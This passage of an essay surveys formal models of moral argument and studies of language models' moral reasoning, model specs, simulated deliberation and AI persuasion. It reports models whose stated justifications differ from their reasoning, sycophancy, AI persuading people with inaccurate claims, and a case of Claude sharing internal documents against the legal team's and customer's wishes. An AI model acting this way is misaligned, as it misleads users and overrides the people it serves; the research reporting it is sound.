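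Both audiences accept the necessity argument, and Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it. Two people with opposite values can therefore agree that Hal may take the insulin, and can see that they disagree only about payment. Averaging their views would lose this information, and might require Hal to pay half. Dung's original method would also go wrong, because it ignores values. Poverty would defeat compensation, leaving ownership undefeated. Ownership would then defeat necessity, and Hal would not be allowed to take the insulin.

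### What the modeller decides

Carla is diabetic too, so someone could object that Hal is endangering her life. This objection promotes life and attacks the necessity argument. The compensation argument attacks the objection on the grounds that Carla is safe if Hal properly compensates her. For the audience that puts life first, the compensation argument promotes the lower value, so its attack fails and the objection defeats the necessity argument. For the audience that puts property first, the attack succeeds and the necessity argument survives, so only this audience now allows Hal to save his life.

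Bench-Capon points out this odd result and avoids it by adding that Carla has plenty of insulin. The framework treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because denying the facts is wishful thinking. Both audiences then accept necessity again. The rule is sensible, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever labels an argument as fact, because no audience can then reject the argument by ranking its values differently. Whether Carla has "plenty" depends on how large a reserve a diabetic ought to keep, and Carla might want a larger one than Hal does.

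The framework also restricts what people can express. According to *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), each argument relates to only one value. Replacing Carla's insulin protects both her property and her life, but the modeller has to choose one. The paper also defines an audience as a strict ordering of the values, so people who regard two values as on a par cannot record this.

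The list of attacks matters even more. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, published a year earlier, analyses the same accident with the same two values but treats compensation as an objection to Hal, who was justified only if he replaced what he took. It also includes the danger to Carla and the argument that nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's. Neither audience in that version accepts the necessity argument. In the 2003 paper, compensation is a reply on Hal's behalf, and the audience that puts property first accepts necessity even when the danger to Carla is included. Both versions are reasonable readings of the story. Bench-Capon calls an argument that no audience accepts "indefensible", and someone who saw only the earlier result might think logic had settled the matter.

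Bench-Capon acknowledges that the method assumes that the people in the dispute already agree on which arguments to consider and which of them attack which others, and that they all regard the values as worth promoting.

### Strengths instead of rankings

A ranking of values also ignores degree. For an audience that puts life first, an argument based on life survives every attack based on property, whether the danger to life is certain death or a slight risk, and whether the property is a dose of insulin or a house. Quantitative argumentation deals with this by giving each argument a base score from 0 to 1 for its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. Arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each attack or support has a weight, also from 0 to 1, for how much one argument affects the other.

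There are several ways to calculate an argument's final strength. In a common one, if a claim has base score *b*, one supporter and one attacker, and *s* and *a* are their strengths multiplied by their weights, then

Strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *a*) if *s* is at least *a*

Strength = *b* − *b* × (*a* − *s*) if *a* is greater

Suppose the claim that Hal was justified starts at 0.5. The argument that he saved his life supports the claim with strength 0.9, and the argument that he took Carla's property attacks it with strength 0.6. Both have full weight. The difference between them is 0.3, so the claim's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65.

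*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding changes to the weights that would give a disputed claim the strength a critic wants. The program calculates how sensitive the claim's strength is to each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that helps, and repeats until it reaches the target. A critic who thinks Hal's claim should have a strength of 0.4 would learn that the weight on saving his life has to fall from 1 to about 0.44, and could then consider whether she agrees with that weight. Changing the weights can only move the claim's strength between 0.2 and 0.95, so someone who thinks Hal had no justification would have to challenge the scores or add an argument.

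Yin and colleagues' example has the same problem. A recommender rates a film at 0.827, and a user thinks it deserves 0.3. By the published figures, removing all support for the film and giving the one attack on it full weight would lower the rating only to about 0.79, because the film starts with a high base score. The user disagrees with that base score, which the method leaves fixed. Yin and colleagues show how to calculate the range of ratings that changing the weights can produce, so a system could at least tell the user that 0.3 is outside it.

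On randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, the program reached its target strength every time, in under 1.5 seconds on average. The target was halfway between the lowest and highest strengths that the weights allowed. The tests involved no users, so they don't show whether people find the search helpful.

The program also finds weights for any result within range without requiring a reason, so a hospital manager could use it to justify a decision already made. The method helps critics change a result but not decide whether their challenge is good. Using numbers also brings back the single scale that value-based frameworks avoid, since everything said about Hal now has a strength between 0 and 1.

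### Systems that argue with their users

In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) make the general case for building such systems. They argue that a contestable system needs an explanation method that gives a challenger grounds to object, a way to interact with that person, and a way to correct itself. In their example, a bank refuses loans to anyone without continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave could dispute the refusal, the rule as it applied to her, or the model as a whole.

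Many explanation tools would tell her only that the career break counted against her. Leofante and colleagues point out that seeing the rule puts her in a stronger position, because she can then object that it penalises parents. The bank could respond by adding an exception for parental leave. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have solved parts of the problem separately and that complete systems will take considerable engineering. They also require the system to correct any problem "successfully raised", which leaves open who decides that a challenge has succeeded and whether the bank could end up judging objections to its own rules.

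A related proposal, which the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, would stop the system from recommending anything. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argues that decision support should present the evidence for and against each option and leave the person to judge. People who see a recommendation first may accept or dismiss it without much thought. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale.

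User studies of evaluative AI have produced conflicting results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation, but were slightly more likely to ignore the system when it could have helped. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants did not engage much with the evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs with 290 people, who had to detect whether a theme was present. It measured how well they could detect the theme separately from how readily they said yes, because two designs can produce equally accurate decisions but make people prone to different mistakes.

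All three experiments set tasks with right answers, but a committee's decision about whether Hal should pay can't be scored for accuracy in the same way. A better test for moral questions might be whether people who disagree can state each other's reasons more accurately after using the system, or whether they find considerations they had missed.

Two proposals from 2026 combine these ideas with argumentation. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe a graph in which symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. With every base score at a neutral 0.5 and every weight at 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator gets 0.31. They intend the ranking to inform a doctor's decision, not replace it. But the tie depends on those default settings, and the system must rank one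 treatment above another or score them equally, so it cannot mark a choice as hard.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model draft the arguments and a separate program calculate which ones stand. Each argument would link to the text it came from, so that users could catch any the model made up. A doctor could add that the patient has a condition that makes the drug unsafe, and the program would recalculate its recommendation. This division is attractive because the same graph of arguments always gives the same result. Vasileiou and colleagues note that nobody has yet established whether people would take longer to correct the arguments than to decide alone, whether they could find the mistakes, or whether the work would tire them.

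### When moral theories disagree

People can also disagree, or be unsure, about which moral theory is true. In their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a way to choose between acts when the theories are comparable. A person's credence in a theory is her confidence that it is true, from 0 to 1. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an act measures how strongly the theory favours that act. For each act, she multiplies each theory's score by her credence in the theory and adds up the results. The total is the act's expected choiceworthiness, and she picks the act with the highest total.

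| | Credence | Act x | Act y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.7 | 5 | 0 |
| Theory B | 0.3 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Act x wins. Doubling theory B's scores gives y a score of 20 and a total of 0.3 × 20, or 6.0, so y now wins by 6.0 to 3.5. Theory B still makes the same recommendation, and the relative sizes of the differences between its scores are unchanged. Only the unit has changed, as in a switch from yards to feet. Any increase of more than a sixth would have reversed the result.

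The answer therefore depends on an exchange rate between the theories, which neither theory provides. A utilitarian can say that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, and a believer in rights can say that torture is much worse than theft, but these claims don't determine how many lives saved would offset one act of torture.

One response, proposed by the philosopher Ted Lockhart in 2000, is to rescale each theory's scores so that the best available act gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Act x then wins by 0.70 to 0.30. But suppose someone suggests a third act, z, which gets −45 under theory A and 0 under theory B. Theory A's scores now run from −45 to 5, so after rescaling x gets 1 and y gets 0.9. The total for y rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93, while x stays at 0.70, so adding an act that nobody would choose changes the recommendation from x to y.

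When moral theories score acts but share no common unit, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest giving each theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. That variance depends on which acts the calculation covers. Equalising it also has a moral drawback, because a theory that treats the choice as trivial may get as much influence as one that treats it as catastrophic.

Some moral theories don't score acts. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that researchers who let theories vote had trouble comparing utilitarian scores with verdicts that an act is permissible or not. Kolker and colleagues instead use a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which compares acts by imagining how each might look afterwards. Suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If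 you toss and lose, you can still defend the choice because you had a good chance of something much better. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you gave up that chance. The procedure therefore recommends the coin toss without requiring an exact measure of how much more the holiday is worth than the apple.

The procedure can also include a rule against gambling. Choosing the coin then breaks a rule, and choosing the apple wastes a chance at the prize, so either choice can be criticised afterwards. If every act can be criticised, Hansson advises choosing the one that is most acceptable in its most likely outcomes. A designer still has to decide whether the rule and the prize count equally or one takes precedence.

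One advantage of a formal calculation over an informal weighing of moral theories is that it makes explicit how the stakes under one theory compare with those under another. Two people who favour different acts can then see whether they disagree about how likely each theory is to be true or about how much is at stake under each.

### Revising principles and judgements together

Argumentation frameworks and expected choiceworthiness take people's values and credences as given. But people also change their minds as they deliberate, as some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees did. In 2021 the philosophers Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. It starts with a list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person has commitments, which are the sentences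 she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model scores the combination on three aims:

Score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory fits her current commitments. Systematicity measures how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles, and faithfulness measures how close she has stayed to her original commitments. The weights are the authors' illustrative values. The model finds the best theory for her commitments, then the best commitments given that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

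Suppose someone thinks Hal may take the insulin but a starving man may not steal bread. She could keep both judgements by adopting a complicated theory that treats medicine and food differently. Or she could adopt one principle, that people may take what they need to survive, and give up her judgement about the bread. Here are some invented scores for the two positions.

| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
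|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both judgements | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Adopt the single principle | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.86 |

The single principle scores higher in the model. If the weights for systematicity and faithfulness are swapped, keeping both judgements scores 0.94 and the single principle about 0.82. Philosophers have long argued over whether a simple theory should override a firm conviction about a case. The model usefully makes that argument explicit as a disagreement about two weights, but it cannot determine which weights are right.

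Two people can also use the same weights, start from different commitments and reach different equilibria. In simulations published in 2023, the philosopher Andreas Freivogel found that the process increased agreement without producing a unique result. Many people hope for the same from moral argument. But the basic model keeps its list of sentences and logical relations fixed, so it can't represent someone changing her mind because she heard something new.

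### Who may add an argument?

The table shows what a critic could do at three of the four levels of contestation.

| Model | Verdict | Weights and rules | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung's frameworks | Find a mistake in which arguments survive | Dispute an attack | Add an argument |
| Value-based frameworks | Find a mistake for a particular audience | Rank the values differently | Add an argument or a value |
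| Quantitative argumentation | Find a mistake in a strength | Change a base score or a weight | Add an argument |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Dispute a theory's score for an act | Change a credence or a scale | Add a theory |
| Formal reflective equilibrium | Find a position with a higher score | Change the weights of the three aims | Add a sentence |

It is easier to add new considerations to these models than to a kidney formula or a fixed survey. Adding an argument to a graph doesn't require collecting new data or retraining a model, and everyone can see what it changed.

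The fourth level, authority, is different because the institution being challenged owns the program. Someone could add the argument that a hospital has no right to make such decisions by computer, and have it attack every recommendation. If no other argument defeated it, the program would correctly report that no recommendation was acceptable. But the hospital could still delete the argument or ignore the result.

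Someone also has to control what goes into the graph. Yin, Miller and colleagues assume that the graph is already correct, though they admit that building one reliably is a major bottleneck. They also worry that users will add misleading evidence, by accident or on purpose, and suggest "permissioned contribution" and giving more weight to sources people trust. Some control of this kind is necessary, because Dung's scheme accepts a false argument if nobody answers it. But the people who grant permission would decide which objections enter the graph, and patients and their families are unlikely to be the first to get permission.

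Deciding that one argument attacks another takes judgement too. In Vasileiou and colleagues' example, the system recommends a drug partly because it treats the patient's illness effectively. The example treats the doctor's warning that the drug is unsafe for this patient as an attack on the claim that it is effective. But a drug can be both effective and unsafe, so the warning really attacks the step from "effective" to "prescribe". The recommendation changes correctly either way, but if the hospital used the same graph to decide which drugs to stock, it would wrongly reject this one as ineffective. Argumentation schemes, templates that list the standard questions to ask about each type of argument, can help people spot such mistakes, and researchers also use them to test language models.

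A formal model can also represent disputes about attacks. In 2009 the computer scientist Sanjay Modgil extended Dung's frameworks so that an argument can attack an attack. Carla could then argue that the poverty argument does not answer her claim to compensation, and the program would take this into account. But someone has to accept that her new argument undermines the attack, and anyone who disagrees needs a further argument. This is Kant's regress again, and the modeller ends it by deciding when to stop adding arguments.

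A graph could include the 58-year-old carer's argument that looking after her brother should count in kidney allocation. But somebody would have to let her add it, choose a value for it, and decide whether the argument for giving kidneys to the patients who will live longest attacks it. If they turned her away, the program would calculate the acceptable arguments without hers, and the result would look the same as if she had never objected.

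## Can a language model's moral reasons be challenged?

The carer could argue to a chatbot, without anyone's permission, that looking after her disabled brother should count in kidney allocation. The model will reply to that argument even if its developers never thought about caregiving, and she can object to the reply. Neither a kidney formula nor Delphi allows this exchange. Language models therefore seem to restore much of what formalisation removes, because they accept objections in ordinary words and have no fixed list of factors.

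An early objection comes from *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Delphi, which argues that language models can't take part in a debate because they imitate text without intending to communicate, and so lack the agency that debate requires. That may be true, but a hospital can answer for its chatbot's advice even if the chatbot can't. The carer would still want to know whether the model's reasons hold up under questioning and whether a good objection changes its advice.

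### Two hundred dilemmas under questioning

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested nine models on 200 dilemmas in which neither option was clearly better. With no correct answers to compare against, they measured how well each model could defend whatever it decided. They took their questions from Douglas Walton's argumentation schemes and their marking criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier, who holds that an argument's premises should be acceptable, relevant and together sufficient grounds for the conclusion. The test had four phases:

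1. The model answered the dilemma. The researchers separated the reasoning it produced before its verdict from the justification it presented to the reader.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the main type of argument in each text and adapted that type's critical questions to the case.
3. The original model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately scored the answers on Govier's criteria, first one by one and then as a whole.

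Suppose a model says that the carer should get priority because this would protect her brother. The judge would probably classify this as value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it promotes a value. The model might then have to say whether anything else would protect the brother equally well, and what other patients would lose if the carer got priority.

Two texts and two judges for each answer would have produced 7,200 scored defences. Of these, 400 were unavailable because OpenAI returns GPT-5.4's reasoning only in encrypted form, and another 22 were lost to refusals and processing errors, leaving 6,778. A defence failed if it got the lowest mark on at least one criterion. Overall, 18.2% failed, but two models produced about two thirds of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% of the time and Llama 3.3 failed 50.6%, while the other seven models ranged from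 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 12.8% for Mistral Large.

Some of Llama's failures occurred because it often didn't follow the format that separated reasoning from answer. Claude judged its own defences, but GPT-5.4 failed them at nearly the same overall rate. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people decided the other 352. Chance could account for much of that agreement, since two judges who each randomly marked 18% of defences as failures would agree about 70% of the time.

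Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the models did not collapse under questioning. This is some evidence against the worry behind Haas and colleagues' facsimile problem, that models only imitate moral reasoning. But the questions were standard for a well-known theory, and both judges were language models, so a good enough imitation might also have passed.

### When a concession lowers the score

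Most of the failed defences failed because the judges found their grounds insufficient. Few were irrelevant or rested on unacceptable claims. Hedging may explain the low scores on grounds, since defences that scored badly were about as long as those that scored well but used words like "might" and "perhaps" roughly 50% more often. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their position in only 2.1% of cells. More often, they kept the position and added conditions to it.

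For example, a model questioned about the carer might reply that she should have priority only if her brother has nobody else to look after him. The judges would probably mark this down, because the model is now defending a narrower claim than it started with. On a hospital committee, the same reply could be progress, because a good question has led someone to narrow a claim that was too broad.

Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their marking scheme records the narrowing but not whether it was justified. They cite Walton and Erik Krabbe, who argued that discussion is equally pointless with someone who retreats at every difficulty and someone who never retreats. The researchers think the models were mostly evading, but their evidence is limited. They searched the defences for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection" and found none in 96.7% of them, but this search could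 not distinguish evasion from honest concession. They also accept that concession is legitimate when a model is answering a person who can accept or reject what it says.

A ranking of models by this test therefore depends on a disputed view of good argument. Someone judging debating skill would admire GPT-5.4's 1% failure rate, but someone who wants a model to respond to objections would first need to know how many of Claude's concessions were reasonable. A model trained to score higher might learn to resist good objections as well as bad ones.

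### The reasons a reader sees

The study found that the models' reasoning was easier to defend than the polished justification that followed it. This held in all eight models whose reasoning, or a summary of it, was available. The differences were small, at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers pooled the models. They suggest that models mention more drawbacks when they are not writing for a reader. But models could see both texts when defending their reasoning and only the justification when defending that, and the researchers could not rule out that this explains the gap.

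The main type of argument also changed between the reasoning and the justification in many dilemmas, ranging across the eight models from 20.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 42% for Llama. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. A single judge classified all the arguments, so inconsistent labelling may account for some of the changes, but random mistakes would not double the share of one type.

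Rebutting a model's stated reason may therefore not change its verdict. The chatbot's stated reason to the carer might be that counting dependants would lead to more deaths, although its reasoning had been mainly about treating patients equally. She could find good evidence that it would not and still get the same verdict. Even the reasoning text may not show what produced the verdict, since earlier research found that models can leave out things that influenced them. Outsiders cannot read GPT-5.4's reasoning, and they can read only summaries of Claude's and Gemini's, which the companies' software generates.

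A model can also state a good reason and then fail to follow it. *CLASH* (2025), which tests models on high-stakes dilemmas, describes a case where two small models noted that waiting in an emergency room went against a character's core value. When asked whether the character would find the wait acceptable, both answered "ambiguous" instead of "no".

### The same case in different words

In a companion study, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave the same nine models three simulated decisions to make. In the first, the model monitored a chemical leak and had orders to wait for lawyers before intervening. In the second, it had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it had to decide whether to answer a customer's question about data or send a link to the company's policy. The researchers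 wrote each situation in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times.

Some changes in verdict were sensible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's pension. But verdicts also changed when only the wording changed. The table compares each model's largest wording-driven change, in percentage points, with its results in the questioning study.

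| Model | Failed defences | Argument type changed | Largest change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | Unknown (encrypted) | 97 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 21.0% | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 21.5% | 75 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 21.5% | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 20.5% | 77 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 23.0% | 88 |
| Mistral Large | 12.8% | 33.5% | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 42.0% | 73 |
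| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 37.5% | 99 |

GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts best, but at one level of seriousness its verdict depended almost entirely on the wording. A model can therefore be good at defending a decision that rephrasing the question would have changed.

Libert and colleagues also added information that made everyone involved agree on one option. In the data scenario, GPT-5.4 then chose that option every time, while Claude chose the other in more than a quarter of trials. In some of those trials, Claude still chose to give the customer details from internal documents after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. Claude's commitment to openness had helped keep its answers consistent in the ambiguous version, but here it made Claude unresponsive to the people it was supposed to serve.

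The rewording figures are each model's worst result, and three scripted scenarios with a single yes-or-no action are a narrow test. An older study, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), found that models behaved "as if guided by nearly stable moral principles", though it too reported that they were highly sensitive to phrasing. Both findings could be true if a model answers consistently within one format but changes its answers when the format changes.

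Unstable verdicts make it hard to tell whether an objection has worked. If the chatbot advises against counting caregiving, then agrees with the carer after she explains her situation, any rewording might have had the same effect. Models also tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so a bad argument might have worked just as well. An auditor could check by running the case many times in several wordings, with her argument, with a bad argument and with none, but the carer would see only one conversation.

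### Written norms

Even if she persuades the chatbot, it will usually give the next patient its old answer. To change what it tells everyone, she would have to persuade the company that trains it. Companies have made this somewhat easier by publishing the norms they train their models to follow, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

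In one Model Spec example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the model should write the plan, and it violates the Spec if it dwells on the need to justify the business ethically. Someone who thinks this is wrong can quote the passage and say why. If OpenAI had published nothing, they would know only that the model had written a plan, not whether this was policy or a mistake.

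OpenAI argues that if a model's only rule were to be "helpful and safe", the model would decide what to refuse and people would have no way to debate the choice. It also reports that its staff often reached agreement once they had written down a trade-off precisely enough to see where they differed. These are good reasons to make norms explicit, even though they are written in prose that a network has to interpret.

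OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. A user can therefore change many default behaviours by asking, but cannot argue the model out of a firm boundary.

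Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Members of the public can send feedback, and OpenAI says this has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. In 2025 the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and revised some passages where they did not. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2023, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them. It later added a principle from the results, about respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The companies chose whom to ask and which suggestions to adopt.

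Changing the text does not guarantee a change in behaviour. OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In March it had said that such gaps can arise because training lags behind changes to the text, because training cannot cover every situation, or because a model may learn to give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere. OpenAI has released test scenarios for checking how closely its models comply, which help critics separate the complaint that a norm is bad from the complaint that the model does not follow it.

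The text also has to settle hard cases so that people can argue about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases. Two people could both endorse "care" and "human agency" and still disagree about how a chatbot should treat a patient who wants to stop dialysis.

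### Simulating the people affected

A model could try to anticipate objections. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) starts from the contractualist idea that a decision is justified if the people it affects would agree to it. Nobody can consult everyone about each reply a chatbot gives, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose that models approximate the agreement, with more effort in harder cases. One of their prompts tells the model to use "virtual bargaining" if a case is unusual and at least moderately important. The model lists everyone involved, looks for solutions that would benefit them all, and simulates how they would negotiate if they could all attend.

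This could help to include people who would otherwise be forgotten. A model that had to list everyone with a stake in kidney allocation might well include patients' dependants. But the model would also write what each person said and determine whether the case was unusual enough for them to be heard. If a simulated patient had replaced Clive Grawe in Dallas and failed to make his point, the planners might never have known it was missing.

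*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared simulated discussions with real ones. In each of 1,980 runs, five AI agents completed a survey on one of 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had already debated. In two thirds of the runs, the agents discussed the topic before taking the survey again, and in the rest they retook it without discussion. The models dated from late 2025. Their discussions were about as respectful and well justified as human ones, scoring 2.94 out of 4 against 2.98.

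To find out whether the agents had reasoned together, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index from political science. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are:

Index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two similarities)

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.3, the gap is 0.5. A group would score 0 if every pair had this gap and 1 if no pair had any gap. People who want different policies can still score well if they disagree as much about the considerations as about the policies.

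Human assemblies raised their scores by about 0.10 on average, while AI groups with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.03. The margins of error for these averages overlap, so the difference is uncertain. The AI groups did best on a practical question about a bridge and got worse on contested topics such as Swiss health care. The difference in diversity is much clearer. On a measure of how far apart participants' survey answers were, human groups began at 18.8 and moved closer together, while the AI groups began at about 6.5 and moved slightly apart. The transcripts contained few real disagreements.

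Flechtner then gave the agents personas based on the views of real assembly members. This raised starting diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but did not improve the index. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so better personas might still improve the index. Flechtner also acknowledges that the index leaves out power and forms of expression other than stated views, so, like the marking scheme in the questioning study, it depends on a particular idea of good deliberation.

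Other simulations start from even less information. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulates a South Korean public deliberation about two nuclear reactors. It represents each real participant only by age, sex, province, occupation, party and first survey answer, so the model has to invent the participant's reasons. Simulated panels can still help prepare a real meeting. *Simulating Ethics* (2025), a trial of AI debate panels on medical dilemmas, discusses potential uses but warns that what the personas say may be unreliable. An organiser could use such a panel to list objections, then ask real patients what is missing from the list.

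### A machine that drafts the compromise

Other systems leave the arguing to people and use AI to mediate. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts statements that it predicts the whole group will accept. The members rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one, and the model then revises it. In tests in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

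Flechtner doesn't dispute this result but says it leaves open whether the participants reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that each of them could tolerate. For example, the carer and a transplant surgeon might both endorse the statement that "allocation should respect each patient's circumstances". The carer would be thinking of her brother and the surgeon of the patient's health, and the surgeon could keep using the same formula. Flechtner would ask participants which statement they preferred and also measure their reasoning before and after the process.

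Mediation has an advantage over simulation because the opinions and criticisms come from people who can reject the result. But a fluent summary can end an argument too early. A mediator could reduce this risk by also publishing what the group still disagrees about, in words that each side accepts.

### Winning the exchange

A chatbot that defends its verdict may persuade people whether or not the verdict is right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. They moved opinion by 8.3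 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours training against it. A hospital could limit its chatbot similarly, but a patient would still be arguing with something about as persuasive as a champion debater.

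The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. So if the carer gives up or comes away convinced after a long exchange with a hospital's chatbot, that is weak evidence that the chatbot was right.

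There are reasons not to exaggerate the danger. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, and the questions were about policy, so a chatbot told to set out both sides might have much less effect. Among the people the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that AI could help small charities and campaigners compete with richer opponents, and a patient could also use it to argue her side.

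Some researchers hope to use such contests by having two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*. They first recorded which answer each model favoured, then found that models were more persuasive when arguing for that answer. They take this as evidence that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But on a moral question, the answer a model favours may not be the right one. If the hospital and the carer used the same model, and it already leaned against counting dependants, the carer would probably get the less persuasive argument.

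## Can the people affected contest a formalised judgement in practice?

The carer has to live with the result if she loses an argument with a hospital about its formula, but the hospital can keep the formula even if it loses.

### Who understands the formula, and who chooses it

Critics of formal ethics argue that it shifts power towards people who understand the formalism and people who decide where to use it. Anyone can call a decision unfair, but they may need mathematics or logic unrelated to ethics to dispute the formula behind it. For example, Kyle Bogosian proposed that machines choose by expected choiceworthiness, and someone who dislikes the result has to work out which of the underlying scores or credences she rejects. Formalisation may also leave less room for empathy, which Habermas's ideal discussion requires. Empathy takes time, and automation usually aims to save time.

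Ordinary argument also favours educated people, and a patient who speaks poorly in meetings may do better with a calculator. The critics accept that debate always takes some skill, but they want experts to put formal results back into everyday language and answer people who disagree.

Control over where a formula applies is harder to share. Tesla announced in 2016 that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving, a year before Germany's ethics commission published its guidelines. A car can act only on distinctions that its sensors and computer can make, so the company had already limited which ethical rules its cars could follow. Unlike buyers, pedestrians could not opt out by choosing another car. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich adds that scale changes the problem. Drivers approaching a crossing each judge a little differently whether someone is about to step out,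 whereas one software update can make a million cars respond in the same way. An update can also correct bad behaviour in all of them, but the company decides whether to send it.

The critics also worry that a machine could improve people's behaviour without bringing about moral progress, which they think requires many people to understand why a new norm is better than the old one. The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. A nurse might learn from MedEthEx that she should accept a patient's refusal of treatment, but she understands the answer only if she can explain it and work out what to do when the next patient's reasons are different. Hills thinks this ability comes with practice, and that advice can help people develop it if they think it over instead of just believing it.

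This is a demanding definition. If software stopped hospitals from discriminating, patients would be better off even if no doctor understood why, and it would be odd to deny that this was a moral improvement. Understanding matters more for finding the next mistake, because somebody has to notice when the software enforces a wrong norm, and people who have only followed its advice may not be able to explain why the norm is wrong.

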